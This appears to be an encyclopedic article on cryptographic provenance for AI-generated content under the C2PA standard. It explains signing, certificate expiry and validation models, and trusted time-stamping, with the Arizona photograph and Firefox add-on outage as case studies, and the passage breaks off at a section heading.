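# Key revocation and expiry in cryptographic provenance for AI-generated content

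## How a signed provenance record works

Cryptographic provenance records where digital content came from in a way that others can check later. A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator records how it made or changed a file, attaches that record to the file, and signs the two together with a secret number. The recipient's software can then detect any change made since the signing and identify whose product signed the file. Web browsers and PDF documents have relied on these techniques for decades, and generative AI gave people a reason to apply them to pictures, video, audio and text.

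The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body that released its first specification in December 2021. C2PA calls a provenance record a manifest and markets it under the name Content Credentials. Each manifest depends on a signing key and a certificate, which is a signed statement that the key belongs to a named holder between two dates. Certificates expire, keys can be stolen, and issuers sometimes revoke a certificate, meaning they withdraw it before it expires. How to treat content signed before any of these events depends partly on what the signature covered.

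### Making the record

C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a white paper for version 2.4 of the standard, gives the example of an imaginary company, Fabrikam, whose text-to-image program produces a picture at 14:30 on 15 March 2026.

The program computes a hash of the finished picture. A hash is a fixed-length number that a public algorithm derives from a file's bytes. With SHA-256, one of the three algorithms that C2PA allows, the number is 256 bits long however large the file is. The same bytes always give the same hash, changing a single pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash. A match is therefore very strong evidence that two files are byte-for-byte identical. A hash does not measure resemblance, so if a website recompresses the picture, the hash changes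 even if no viewer could tell the two versions apart.

The record usually sits inside the image file, and a hash cannot cover a record that contains that same hash. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials* (version 2.3, December 2025), solves this by letting the software reserve space for the record, skip that space when it hashes the file, and fill in the record afterwards. C2PA advises skipping only one stretch of the file where possible, to prevent a forger from inserting material into the unhashed parts.

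Fabrikam's program next adds statements about the picture, which C2PA calls assertions. It records an action ("created"), the time, its own name and version number, and a code from a vocabulary maintained by the press-standards body IPTC. The code here, *trainedAlgorithmicMedia*, means that a trained model made the whole picture without using existing media as its main input. Other codes cover photographs retouched with a model and composites with at least one AI-made part. The program can add a fuller disclosure that names the model and gives the degree of human oversight. It can also include the prompt and the random seed, though C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal data.

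The program does not sign these statements one by one. It hashes each of them, lists the hashes in a short document called the claim, and signs the claim. One of the statements holds the hash of the picture, so a single signature covers everything. Writing H for the hash and a₁ to aₙ for the statements:

claim = [H(a₁), …, H(aₙ)] plus some details of the software

signature = Sign(secret key, claim)

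If a forger changes a pixel, the picture no longer matches the hash in its statement. The forger can update the statement, but then it no longer matches the claim. Updating the claim as well invalidates the signature, which the forger cannot redo without the secret key.

That key is one of a pair. The secret key is a number that only the signer should be able to use, and the public key is a second number computed from it. This computation is easy, but nobody has a feasible way to work out the secret key from the public key with today's computers. The signature is a third number, computed from the secret key and the claim together. Anyone who has the public key can test whether a signature matches a claim, but the public key doesn't help them produce a new signature.

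A public key does not identify its holder, so the program attaches a certificate that ties the key to Fabrikam. The certificate comes from a certificate authority (CA), an organisation that checks who holds a key and then signs a statement naming the holder, a permitted purpose, and a start and end date. The CA's own key usually has a certificate from a higher CA, and so on up to a root certificate, forming a certificate chain. C2PA requires the signing software to include every certificate below the root and advises it to leave out the root, because the checking software should already have a copy.

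### Checking the record

Some months later, somebody opens the picture in an application that contains a validator, the software that checks provenance records. The validator hashes the picture again, skipping the same stretch of bytes, and compares the result with the hash in the record. It also hashes each statement and compares the results with those in the claim. Finally, it uses the public key from Fabrikam's certificate to check the signature. The validator can do all of this without contacting Fabrikam.

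Mathematical checks alone cannot show that a certificate is genuine, because anybody can generate a pair of keys and issue themselves a certificate in Fabrikam's name. A signature made with the private key will pass every test described so far. To guard against this, the validator uses a trust list of the CAs it accepts as starting points. It follows the chain upwards, checking each CA's signature on the certificate below, until it reaches a CA on the list. If it never reaches one, version 2.3 requires it to reject the claim as untrusted.

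C2PA keeps its own trust list instead of using the ones in web browsers. According to C2PA (2025), provenance is a different problem, in which it matters that only trusted parties can issue credentials. A validator may also accept other lists, including ones its user has chosen, so two validators can disagree about the same file even when both are working correctly.

The full procedure in version 2.3 has six parts, which C2PA lists in no particular order: the statements, any earlier files that went into this one, the time-stamp, the certificate's revocation status, the signature, and the content. The result is graded well-formed, valid or trusted, and each grade includes the one before. C2PA acknowledges that when the picture's hash does not match, the validator cannot tell whether the picture was altered or paired with the wrong record.

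### What a valid signature shows

If every check passes, the viewer knows that someone able to obtain signatures from Fabrikam's key signed these statements along with these exact bytes, and that a CA on the trust list had certified the key as Fabrikam's. The checks don't test whether the statements are true. If a fault in Fabrikam's program had caused it to write that a camera took the picture, the checks would still pass.

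In the explainer for version 2.4, C2PA writes that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) write in *Media Integrity and Authentication* that a viewer should believe the content only as far as they trust the signer. Their report comes from Microsoft, a co-founder of C2PA, so the standard's own backers acknowledge this limitation.

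The signer does not vouch for everything in the record. The claim has two lists of statements, and C2PA attributes only the "created" list to the signer. The other list holds statements that the software gathered from elsewhere, such as text that a user typed in. A photograph may also carry GPS coordinates in its ordinary metadata, and the hash may cover them, so that any later change can be detected. The signer is still not responsible for their accuracy unless it has repeated them in the "created" list.

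The signer is usually hardware or software rather than a person. The standard has treated it this way since version 2.0, in January 2024, and C2PA's trust list is for certificates issued to such products. A valid record on a news photograph might therefore identify the camera model but not the photographer. Separate extensions can attach a person's or an organisation's identity.

The history may also be incomplete. If somebody crops a picture in a program that doesn't support C2PA and then opens it in one that does, the next record will not list the crop. C2PA treats whoever signs that record as implicitly vouching for the crop too. This is reasonable for a newspaper's picture desk, which looks at what it publishes, but harder to justify for an automatic tool that signs whatever it receives.

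### AI labels and camera claims

A signed provenance record can label content as made or altered by AI, or it can claim that a camera or microphone captured it. YouTube, for example, introduced a "Captured with a camera" notice for videos with suitable records, which PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future for Video* (2024) described as a significant step with numerous caveats. In the file, the two claims may differ by only one code in one statement, but different adversaries target them.

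Someone passing off a synthetic picture as a photograph has no use for an AI label and will remove the record, which is easy to do, or use a generator that never signs. A missing label therefore shows very little, though a label is informative when present. C2PA's own explainer gives the answer "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without a record.

Someone might still forge an AI label to discredit a real photograph. Young and colleagues call attacks that make authentic content look synthetic, or synthetic content look authentic, "reversal" attacks. A crude version doesn't require a stolen key. A person can put a genuine photograph through an AI editing service, ask for a trivial change, and get back a file with a valid and accurate AI label, which a careless display will then present as "made with AI". The record can also specify which part of the image was edited.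 In an example from C2PA's white paper, the software marks a rectangle of 415 by 390 pixels as the only part that a model changed. Young and colleagues recommend that sites that check these records show viewers where such edits are, though viewers may not look closely.

A signed claim that an image came from a camera helps anyone trying to pass off a fake, so a camera's signing key is worth stealing. It is also harder to protect than Fabrikam's key, which can stay on the company's own servers, because a camera maker has to put the key in a device that anyone can buy, including attackers. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline camera cannot support high-confidence results, and that manufacturers need to build in secure enclaves, sealed areas of a chip that can use a key without exposing it. Even with a secure enclave, a working camera pointed at a good print of an AI image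 will produce a validly signed photograph of it.

A stolen key undermines the two claims in different ways. If a thief takes a camera's key, synthetic pictures can pass as photographs, and every real photograph signed with that key comes under suspicion. The main danger with an AI service's key is that the thief will label real pictures as AI-generated. Withdrawing trust from that key may cause synthetic images to lose accurate labels.

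### Who signs, and who must

AI services, camera makers, phone makers and news publishers all have products that sign content. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* lists early examples of each kind, and well-known products include OpenAI's image generator, Leica's M11-P camera and Google's Pixel 10 phone. Government Communications' *Content Credentials* announced in October 2026 that the British government would try signing some of its own digital content. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports that more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates support the standard, though they don't necessarily sign content. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable form. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2026.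 In November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving this to 2 February 2027 for systems already on the market by the original date, but the amending law determines the date that applies to them. California's AI Transparency Act, as amended by Assembly Bill 853 in October 2025, requires large AI providers to embed hidden disclosures in images, video and audio from 2 August 2026. Large online platforms must show users the provenance data they find from 1 January 2027, and makers of new cameras and other recording devices must offer such disclosures from 1 January 2028. Neither law names C2PA, and where the rules allow, providers may use watermarks, which are signals hidden in the content itself, alongside or instead of signed records.

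### Minutes on the web, decades for a picture

Critics have objected to C2PA's use of X.509, the standard certificate format. C2PA replied in 2025 that the format had become well established over more than 30 years, that browsers use it to check websites, and that PDF has used it for signatures since 2000. Both comparisons are accurate, but PDF signing is much closer to C2PA's use of the format.

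A browser checks a website's certificate when it connects, relies on it for a session that may last a few minutes, and doesn't need it afterwards. If the certificate expires the next day, the site's operator installs a new one and visitors notice nothing, because the operator's server supplies the current certificate at every check.

Fabrikam signed its picture once, on 15 March 2026. People may copy it into archives, court files and family albums, and somebody may check a copy in 2046. By then the certificate will have expired, and Fabrikam and its CA may both have closed. Even if Fabrikam is still in business, it cannot re-sign every copy in circulation. The introduction to version 2.3 describes a photograph whose record "would remain valid indefinitely", but under a later passage in the same specification, a record without a time-stamp stops being valid when its certificate expires or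 the issuer revokes it. A trusted time-stamp reconciles the two passages. It is a third party's signed statement that the signature existed by a certain time.

The validator in 2046 has to determine whether the certificate was valid at the moment of signing. Fabrikam's own signature cannot establish when that was, so a third party is needed. The record gives a time, 14:30 on 15 March, but whoever controls the key can enter any time they like. C2PA also lets the signer add a "claimed time of signing" to the signature itself, but for the same reason validators may not rely on it when they decide whether a certificate was in date. If a thief copied Fabrikam's key in June 2026, while the certificate was still in force, they could sign a new image and date it to March. The hash, the signature and the chain would check out exactly as they do for the original.

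## What happens to signed content when a certificate expires

A certificate expires on a date the CA sets when issuing it. The key pair still works after that date. Anyone with a copy of Fabrikam's secret key can still produce signatures that match its public key, and the signature on the picture from March 2026 will still match in 2046. The expiry date has an effect only because validators act on it, and they can do so in several ways that produce different results for the same file.

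### Why certificates have end dates

The best argument for expiry dates is that key thefts often go unnoticed. A CA revokes a certificate after somebody reports a problem, and a careful thief gives the holder nothing to report. With an expiry date, the thief's new signatures eventually fail validation even if nobody discovers the theft, provided that validators can tell new signatures from old ones. This argument favours short lifetimes. Industry rules cut the maximum lifetime of code-signing certificates from 39 months to 460 days for those issued from 1 March 2026.

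Algorithms also become less secure over time, and a key length that is safe today may not be safe in fifteen years. An expiry date lets a CA retire old keys without revoking them one by one. US federal rules phased out short RSA keys this way by requiring at least 2048 bits in signing certificates due to expire at the end of 2008 or later.

Certificate holders also change as companies merge, rename themselves or close, and each renewal lets the CA check again who controls the key. For C2PA certificates, the CA also has the product to check, because C2PA has it record a security level in the certificate, based partly on the product's state on the day of issue. In a ten-year-old certificate, that level would reflect the product as it was ten years earlier.

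The last reason is to keep revocation lists short. CAs use these lists to publish which certificates they have revoked, and they can drop an entry soon after that certificate expires. This makes old content harder to check, because the CA may no longer publish that it revoked an expired certificate.

Expiry is therefore not evidence that anything went wrong. Revocation often is, because a CA may withdraw a certificate early after a key is stolen, though it may also do so only because the holder's details have changed. Losing a key is different from having it stolen. If a fire at Fabrikam destroys the only copy of its secret key, the company can't sign any more pictures with it, but the old ones still pass because checking them doesn't require the secret key. After a theft, Fabrikam probably still has its key and may notice nothing, while the thief signs with a copy under a certificate that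 is still in force.

### Three rules for judging an old signature

*How to avoid the Breakdown of Public Key Infrastructures* (Braun, Hülsing and colleagues, 2013) defines three rules that a validator can apply to the dates in a certificate chain. In a chain of N certificates, certificate 1 is the root and certificate N is the signer's. The start and end dates in certificate k are start(k) and end(k). The signer signs at time s, and the validator checks at time v.

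Under the shell model, every certificate in the chain has to be in date at the moment of checking:

start(k) ≤ v ≤ end(k), for every k from 1 to N

Under the modified shell model, which Braun and colleagues call "extended", every certificate has to have been in date at the moment of signing:

start(k) ≤ s ≤ end(k), for every k from 1 to N

Under the chain model, each certificate has to have been in date when its holder used the key. For the signer, that means the time of signing. For a CA, it means the time when it issued the next certificate down, and the start date of that next certificate usually serves as an approximation:

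start(N) ≤ s ≤ end(N), and start(k−1) ≤ start(k) ≤ end(k−1), for every k from 2 to N

In each case the validator also makes sure that the CA had not revoked the certificate by the moment in question.

Suppose a photo agency has a certificate that is valid from 1 March 2025 to 1 March 2026. The issuing CA's own certificate runs from 1 January 2021 to 1 January 2026, and the root certificate above it is valid until 2035. The agency signs one image on 10 June 2025 and another on 10 February 2026. A validator checks both images on 1 December 2026, and both signing dates are known for certain.

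| Agency signed the image on | Shell model | Modified shell model | Chain model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2025 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| 10 February 2026 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |

The shell model rejects both images because two certificates in the chain have expired by December. It would have accepted the June image throughout 2025 but rejected it from 2 January 2026, when the agency's own certificate still had two months left, because it rejects a signature if any certificate in the chain has expired. The modified shell model accepts the June image, because all three certificates were in date that day, but rejects the February one, because the CA's certificate had expired by then. The chain model accepts the February image despite that expiry, because the CA was entitled to issue certificates when it issued the agency's on 1 March 2025, and the agency's certificate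 was in date in February.

Most applications used the shell model when Braun and colleagues wrote. It suits websites, and the validator needs to know only the current date. However, it is a poor fit for images because they often outlast their certificates, as Saleem and Perazzo of the University of Pisa point out.

The chain model is the most permissive of the three, and Braun and colleagues prefer it. When they wrote, German law required it for qualified electronic signatures, the kind with the highest legal standing. It also needs the most evidence, because the validator must date every signature in the chain, not just the last. If the validator relies on the start date in each certificate, someone who steals an old CA key can get a new certificate accepted by backdating it. No single model has become standard, and a European software library for checking signatures still lets developers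 choose between the shell, hybrid and chain models, according to HARICA's *Enum Class ValidationModel*.

### What C2PA requires

C2PA uses two of these rules, the modified shell model and the shell model, though version 2.3 of its specification doesn't use those names. If the record has a trusted time-stamp that the validator accepts, C2PA applies the modified shell model. It treats the time in the time-stamp as the time of signing and requires the signer's certificate and every CA certificate up to the trust list to have been in date then. If there is no time-stamp, or the validator can't accept it, C2PA applies the shell model, which requires those same certificates to be in date on the day of the check.

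Suppose the agency has the same one-year certificate, but its CA's own certificate lasts until 2030, so only the agency's end date matters. On 10 June 2025 the agency signs two images. Its software obtains a time-stamp for one but not the other, perhaps because the photographer had no connection. Both images pass validation until the agency's certificate expires on 1 March 2026. On 1 December 2026 the validator still accepts the time-stamped image, because the time-stamp is dated 10 June 2025, when the certificate was valid. For the other image it can use only the current date, which is nine months after the certificate expired, so it must reject the record with the code *claimSignature.outsideValidity*. That image's pixels, hash and signature have not changed since June 2025, but an observer who sees only that the check failed can't tell it from an altered image.

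The agency could have prevented this by adding a time-stamp before the certificate expired, which C2PA allows a signer to do after signing. A time-stamp obtained on 20 February 2026 would have kept the image valid, although it would prove only that the signature existed by that date. One obtained on 2 March would not have helped, because the attested time would fall after the certificate's expiry. A late time-stamp also does not help copies of the image that have already left the agency, because it is added only to the agency's own file.

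The time between signing and expiry can be very short. Adobe's certificate for signing C2PA records expired on 1 February 2024, and *Save The Date*, a post that month on the blog hackerfactor, examined a picture with a signature dated 16 January, sixteen days before the expiry. The blog's collection held more than a hundred files whose signatures depended on the expired certificate. Adobe's replacement was valid for one year, as were the few standalone-camera certificates reported in the post. Someone using a camera offline may therefore have months, or only days, to connect it or its files to a time-stamping service.

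A validator that relied on the signer's own date would be easy to fool, as the same post shows, so rejecting a genuine image because of its age is less perverse than it looks. A free Linux program called faketime gives another program a false date, so anyone with an expired certificate and its key can run a C2PA signing tool as though it were two years ago. The owner of a camera can do much the same by setting back its clock. If validators accepted the signer's date, the holder of a key would also have little reason to guard it after the certificate expired.

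The post also concludes that a picture must count as invalid once its signing certificate expires, unless you or someone you trust checked it before then. This is sound if the only evidence of the signing date comes from the signer, but the post doesn't consider trusted time-stamps, which are independent evidence of the date. Records without a time-stamp can cause problems in court. The post's author, who has worked on legal cases, says that photographs can sit unexamined for years. By the time an expert checks them, the certificates may have expired, and the failed check gives the other side a reason to challenge evidence that nobody would have questioned if it had never been signed.

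### The Arizona photograph

On 13 January 2025 Arizona's Secretary of State, Adrian Fontes, announced that his office would publish photographs with Content Credentials. The office used Microsoft's signing tools to take pictures of the state legislature's opening day, and Truepic, a company that sells provenance technology, supplied the display for the public. Truepic's *Fontes Promotes a Transparent Digital Environment on Opening Day* (2025) told voters that when they see the office's media with valid credentials, "they can be assured that the content they are consuming is authentic".

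*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of the pilot's images validated that January but was rejected a year later by the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify and Adobe's Content Authenticity Inspect, although the file had not changed. The team is mainly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, with one author from the US National Security Agency. Krawetz also runs the Hacker Factor blog, so the blog and this study are not independent sources of criticism.

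They present the image as a case of expired credentials, and say that some signed media have become unverifiable "sometimes within months". They don't say in their summary whether the image had a time-stamp. A one-year certificate and no time-stamp would produce this result, in which case both tools were following C2PA's rule. If the image did have a good time-stamp, expiry alone should not have made it fail, and the fault would be in the tools or in the lists of certificates they accept. In either case, a voter who checked the official photograph in 2026 found that it no longer passed the test the state had recommended a year before.

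C2PA promised a better outcome when it replaced its interim trust list, a temporary list of accepted signers and CAs that it froze on 1 January 2026. It said that content signed with a certificate on that list while the certificate was in date "will always be considered valid against the legacy trust model". The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, a guidance page for developers, makes the same promise in nearly the same words. The promise probably covers the Arizona photographs, which date from January 2025, before the official list had replaced the interim one.

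No validator can keep this promise as written, though. The agency's image without a time-stamp was signed while the certificate was valid, but a validator in December 2026 can't establish that. If it accepts the image anyway, it must also accept a forgery made with faketime. The promise would hold if it covered only content with evidence of when it was signed. C2PA has already made a similar correction in the specification. In version 1.3, C2PA wrote that validators could check records "indefinitely regardless of whether the cryptographic credentials" had later expired or been revoked. The corresponding passage in version 2.3 applies to signatures "when combined with trusted time-stamps". The older sentence remains in a companion document on security, in which C2PA also describes trusted time-stamps but doesn't make the promise depend on them.

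Golaszewski and colleagues argue that records that fail this early are incompatible with American record-keeping law. They cite retention periods of 22 months for election records, 25 months for financial records and two years for political advertisements. With a one-year certificate and no time-stamp, even an image signed on the certificate's first day would fail ten months before a 22-month period ended. The agency's image from June 2025 lasted less than nine months.

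"Incompatible" is probably too strong. Retention rules generally require an organisation to keep a record and produce it on request, and an election office that still has the file can do that whether or not the signature validates. But if the signature no longer validates, the office can't use it alone to show that the file is the one it published, which was presumably why it signed the photograph. The office could easily avoid this by time-stamping the image on the day of signing, so that the signature would still validate after all three periods. However, C2PA leaves time-stamps optional, and an office that buys a signing product may not know whether it adds them. Golaszewski and colleagues write that version 2.4, published in April 2026, addresses none of their concerns, so the rule in version 2.3 has probably carried over.

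### The certificate that disabled Firefox's add-ons

The best-known failure of this kind involved add-ons for the Firefox web browser, such as ad blockers, rather than pictures. Since 2015, Firefox has accepted only add-ons signed by its developer, Mozilla. *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019), by Eric Rescorla, the Firefox team's chief technology officer, describes a chain of three certificates. The root certificate is built into the browser, and its key stays offline. Every few years, Mozilla uses that key to sign an intermediate certificate. It then uses the intermediate's key to sign a new certificate for each add-on.

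Nearly all of Firefox's more than 15,000 add-ons depended on a single intermediate certificate, which expired just after 1 a.m. UTC on 4 May 2019. Firefox rechecked each user's add-ons about once every 24 hours, so they failed at different times for different people over the course of a day. Mozilla had nearly had the same accident three years earlier, according to Engadget's *Firefox disabled all add-ons because a certificate expired (updated)* (2019).

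Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, found that Mozilla had foreseen the expiry and had already generated a replacement certificate. However, its teams had different understandings of which date rule Firefox applied, and didn't realise it. The team that ran the signing servers had reason to believe that Firefox didn't check the dates of signing certificates at all. The team that wrote the browser's add-on checks knew that Firefox ignored the dates on each add-on's own certificate, having made that change after a previous outage, but may not have known that a shared security library still checked the date on the intermediate certificate. Firefox was in effect applying the shell model to the intermediate and no date rule to the add-on's own certificate, and nobody had tested what would happen when the intermediate expired.

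Saint-Andre and Miller also ask, without answering, whether it would have been enough for the signature to be valid when Mozilla signed the add-on. The shell model differs from the other two on this question. Unity, whose game engine has its own system of signed packages, treats rejection after expiry as a defect. Its bug tracker entry *package signature validation unexpectedly return an invalid signature status* describes older packages that fail because their signing certificate has expired.

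Mozilla could not re-sign every add-on, because its signing service was too slow to handle thousands in bulk and users would have had to manually update any they had installed from other sites. It first sent out an emergency change suspending the daily recheck, to protect users whose add-ons still worked. Then it made a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old one but a later end date. The signatures on the add-ons' own certificates were also valid under the new certificate, so a browser that had it could build a valid chain for add-ons that still contained the expired one.

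An engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla kept the root key, and several early attempts at the new certificate were wrong. The fix began to go out less than nine hours after the team started work, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours after that. Some users lost data that their add-ons had stored. The new certificate was due to expire in 2025.

This repair depended on Mozilla's control of the browser. Mozilla could deliver a certificate to millions of copies of Firefox, and Firefox would look beyond the certificates inside each add-on. Content Credentials have many validators from different companies, and no one can update them all quickly. A CA whose intermediate certificate had expired could still try Mozilla's method if those validators looked for a newer certificate outside the file.

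The method does not work for the signer's own certificate, which is the one that expired in the agency's case. Version 2.3 requires the signing software to put that certificate in the part of the record that the signature covers, so replacing it with a copy that has a later date would break the signature. The agency therefore has until 1 March 2026 to get its time-stamp.

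## Trusted time-stamps and what they prove

The agency's software gets a time-stamp by sending a hash, not the picture itself, to an outside service called a time-stamping authority (TSA). The TSA adds the current time, signs the hash and the time together, and returns the result.

Haber and Stornetta (1991), in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, developed digital time-stamping at Bellcore, an American telephone research company. They wanted a digital counterpart to the laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages make it hard to insert an entry later. A service could keep a dated copy of every document, but it could then read everything, large files would take a lot of bandwidth and storage, and a customer would lose the proof if the service lost its copy. Sending only a hash keeps the document private and the submission small. If the service also signs the hash and the date,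 the customer holds the proof and the service needn't keep any records.

A dishonest service could still sign a false date, and Haber and Stornetta proposed two remedies. In the first, the service builds part of each receipt into the next. Receipt number n contains the time tₙ, the customer's number idₙ, the customer's hash yₙ, and linking data Lₙ from the receipt before:

receipt n = Sign(service's key, [n, tₙ, idₙ, yₙ, Lₙ])

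Lₙ = [tₙ₋₁, idₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁)]

The service could backdate a document only by inserting it into a sequence whose later receipts other customers already hold. The other remedy needs no central service. The document's hash pseudo-randomly selects k users, who each sign the hash and the date. If a fraction ε of all users would cheat, a forger has to try about (1/ε)ᵏ hashes to find one that selects only users who would cheat. Even if 90% of users were corrupt, selecting 500 of them would mean nearly 10²³ attempts.

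The protocol that C2PA uses requires neither safeguard, so its users have to trust the time-stamping authority (TSA). Transparency logs still use linking. They are public lists that anyone can check for later changes.

### The exchange

Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, defined the protocol, usually known as RFC 3161. For the image that the agency time-stamped on 10 June 2025, it works like this:

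1. The agency's software hashes its signature on the claim. It sends the TSA the hash, the name of the hash algorithm and, preferably, a nonce, which is a large random number used only once.
2. The TSA checks that it recognises the algorithm and that the hash has the right length. The protocol forbids it to examine the hash in any other way. The request doesn't identify the agency.
3. The TSA puts the hash, the nonce, a serial number and the time from its own trusted source into a token, and signs the token with a key that it uses for nothing else.
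4. The agency's software checks the TSA's signature and makes sure that the hash and the nonce are the ones it sent. The nonce stops an attacker from replaying an old answer. The software then stores the token in the provenance record.

The Content Authenticity Initiative compares a TSA to a notary. Unlike most notaries, a TSA doesn't have to know who is asking and knows nothing about the document.

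A token can also include an accuracy value. If the time is t and the accuracy is a, the TSA made the token between t − a and t + a. Normally a checker can tell which of two tokens came first only if their times differ by more than the sum of their accuracies. For example, tokens for 14:30:00 and 14:30:01, each accurate to one second, could have been made in either order.

### What the date shows

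The TSA could not have signed the hash before receiving it, so the token shows that the agency's signature existed by 10 June 2025. It doesn't show when the agency signed or when the photographer took the picture. If the photographer took it in 2019 and the agency signed it in June 2025, the token will still be dated June 2025. Haber and Stornetta wrote that a time-stamp is generally only "evidence that a document has not been back-dated".

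Showing that something is no older than a given date requires different evidence. Kidnappers photograph a hostage with the day's newspaper because nobody could have had that front page a week earlier. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) state the general rule that the document has to report something nobody could have predicted. A front page in a digital picture is weak evidence today because anyone can edit one in.

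A signer can also prove that its signature was made after a certain time by getting a fresh time-stamp first and including it in the data that it signs. Nobody could have predicted the TSA's signature, so the signer's own signature must be later. A second time-stamp, over the signer's signature, then shows that the signing happened between the two stamped times. The picture itself could still be older than both. Haber and Stornetta noted one exception, that a time-stamp limits a document's date in both directions if stamping is part of creating the document. A camera that stamps each picture as it takes it comes close to this, if the camera can be trusted.

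### Stamping the claim or the signature

In C2PA's older time-stamping method, the TSA stamps a hash computed from the claim, while in the newer one it stamps the signature on the claim. Version 2.3 forbids signing software to use the older method, but validators are to keep processing time-stamps made that way.

The choice matters because a claim can exist before anyone signs it. With the older method, a forger could write a claim about a fake picture in June 2025 and have a TSA stamp it. If the forger obtained the agency's key in 2027 and signed the claim, the time-stamp would still show June 2025, when the agency's certificate was in date. The newer method prevents this because the forger needs the key to produce a signature for the TSA to stamp.

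The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has since standardised two orders of signing and stamping for COSE, the signature format that C2PA uses. IETF's *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Header Parameter for Timestamp Tokens* allows software to sign first and keep the time-stamp outside the signature, or to stamp first and have the signature cover the time-stamp. *Secdir telechat review of draft-ietf-cose-tsa-tst-header-parameter-04* favoured dropping the stamp-first option, because implementers might not realise that it offers a different kind of security. C2PA's older method stamped the claim but kept the time-stamp outside the signature. It had the disadvantages of both orders, because the time-stamp didn't date the signature and wasn't protected by it.

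### What the validator checks

Under version 2.3, a validator uses a time-stamp only if:

- the TSA used permitted algorithms, and its signature on the token is correct;
- the hash in the token matches this record's signature, or its claim if the time-stamp is of the older type;
- the TSA's certificate leads to a CA on a list of accepted TSAs, which is separate from the list for signers;
- the time in the token falls between the start and end dates of the TSA's certificate and of each CA certificate above it.

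If any of these tests fails, the validator treats the record as if it didn't have that time-stamp.

A TSA's own certificate expires too, so someone checking the agency's picture in 2046 could ask how they know that the TSA's signature dates from 2025. The C2PA specification simply stipulates that a time-stamp stays valid after the TSA's certificate expires, as long as the time in the token falls within the certificate's validity period. It calls this "a special type of trust extended only to time-stamp authorities".

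But that time comes from the TSA itself. Anyone who gets hold of an old TSA key can create a token bearing any time within the certificate's dates, and the token will pass. The rule is safe only if TSAs guard or destroy their old keys.

Version 2.3 also doesn't require anyone to check whether a CA has revoked the TSA's certificate, at signing or at validation. Adams and colleagues were stricter, writing that software should check the certificate's status when it receives a token, and that if somebody steals a TSA's key, nobody can trust any token signed with it, including those from before the theft. A C2PA validator that skips the check would accept every token signed with the stolen key until somebody took the TSA's CA off the list, and would then reject the genuine ones as well. But skipping the check also means that old pictures remain checkable after a TSA has closed and its CA no longer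 publishes anything about it.

Adams and colleagues suggest two ways to limit the damage. A TSA can log every token it issues, so that investigators can identify the backdated ones, or the signer can get tokens from two TSAs. C2PA allows only one time-stamp in a record, but the agency could add a second in an update manifest, an extra record that adds information without changing the picture. The validator checks the second time-stamp only if the first is missing or fails, so it won't expose a false first one. It could keep the picture's signature valid if C2PA removed the first TSA from its list, provided that the agency obtained the second time-stamp before the agency's certificate expired.

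### Replacing a time-stamp

A signature can't cover its own time-stamp, because the time-stamp is created after the signer signs. C2PA stores the time-stamp in a part of the record that anyone can edit without breaking the signature. Golaszewski and colleagues studied the consequences in a formal analysis of C2PA version 2.2, including its use of RFC 3161.

An analysis using CPSA, a program for analysing security protocols, showed that C2PA's signing software, which the specification calls a generator, and the validator can end up with different times for the same signature. To use CPSA, an analyst describes the messages that each party, here the generator and the validator, sends and receives, and states which keys are secret. Given what one party has seen, the program then works out what else could have happened if an attacker can intercept and replace messages but can't break the cryptography.

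Suppose somebody with a copy of the agency's June picture removes the time-stamp on 20 February 2026, sends the hash of the same signature to another accepted TSA, and inserts the new token. The TSA can't tell that the signature is eight months old. The agency's certificate is valid until 1 March, so every check passes, but the validator now takes 20 February as the time of signing. Golaszewski and colleagues replaced the time-stamp in a real image, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's Verify displayed the altered date without a warning that it might not be the original.

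An outsider can only move the date later, because moving it earlier would require a dishonest TSA, a stolen TSA key, or an older genuine time-stamp on the same signature. The outsider also can't change the picture or the signed statements, so this attack doesn't help anyone pass off a forgery made with an expired certificate. But it could make an old photograph of a riot appear to have been signed this week, or make a photographer's original seem newer than somebody else's copy. A replacement time-stamp dated after 1 March 2026 would make the agency's record fail, but by then an attacker could do the same by deleting the time-stamp.

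Golaszewski and colleagues present this finding under a heading in which they say time-stamps can be "forged or altered". "Forged" is too strong, because the replacement is a genuine time-stamp with a true date. Agreement about the time is also one of three goals they added themselves to the two they attribute to C2PA. Their criticism of the display is fair, though, because viewers who see a date beside a photograph will probably assume it is the date of the photograph. The date shows only that the signature was made no later than that.

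Validators already have one piece of evidence that could help, the signer's own "claimed time of signing", which an outsider can't change because it is inside the signature. Version 2.3 lets a validator check that this time isn't later than the time-stamp, but moving the time-stamp later never makes that check fail. Displaying both dates would reveal the eight-month gap, but an honest photographer who had been offline for eight months would produce the same gap, so the gap alone isn't proof of tampering.

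Golaszewski and colleagues propose putting a time-stamp inside one of the signed statements, where nobody could replace it without invalidating the signature. If that time-stamp covered the picture's hash, it would show that the picture existed by the stamped date and was signed later. The agency would still need a second time-stamp over the signature to keep the record valid after its certificate expired.

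According to the same summary, version 2.3 adopted some of the team's suggestions, probably including the version number. The team had complained that validators contradicted each other partly because there was no version number, and version 2.3 lets signing software declare which version it followed, although validators can ignore the declaration. Version 2.3 still keeps the time-stamp outside the signature, so an outsider can replace it.

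### When the signature doesn't cover the picture

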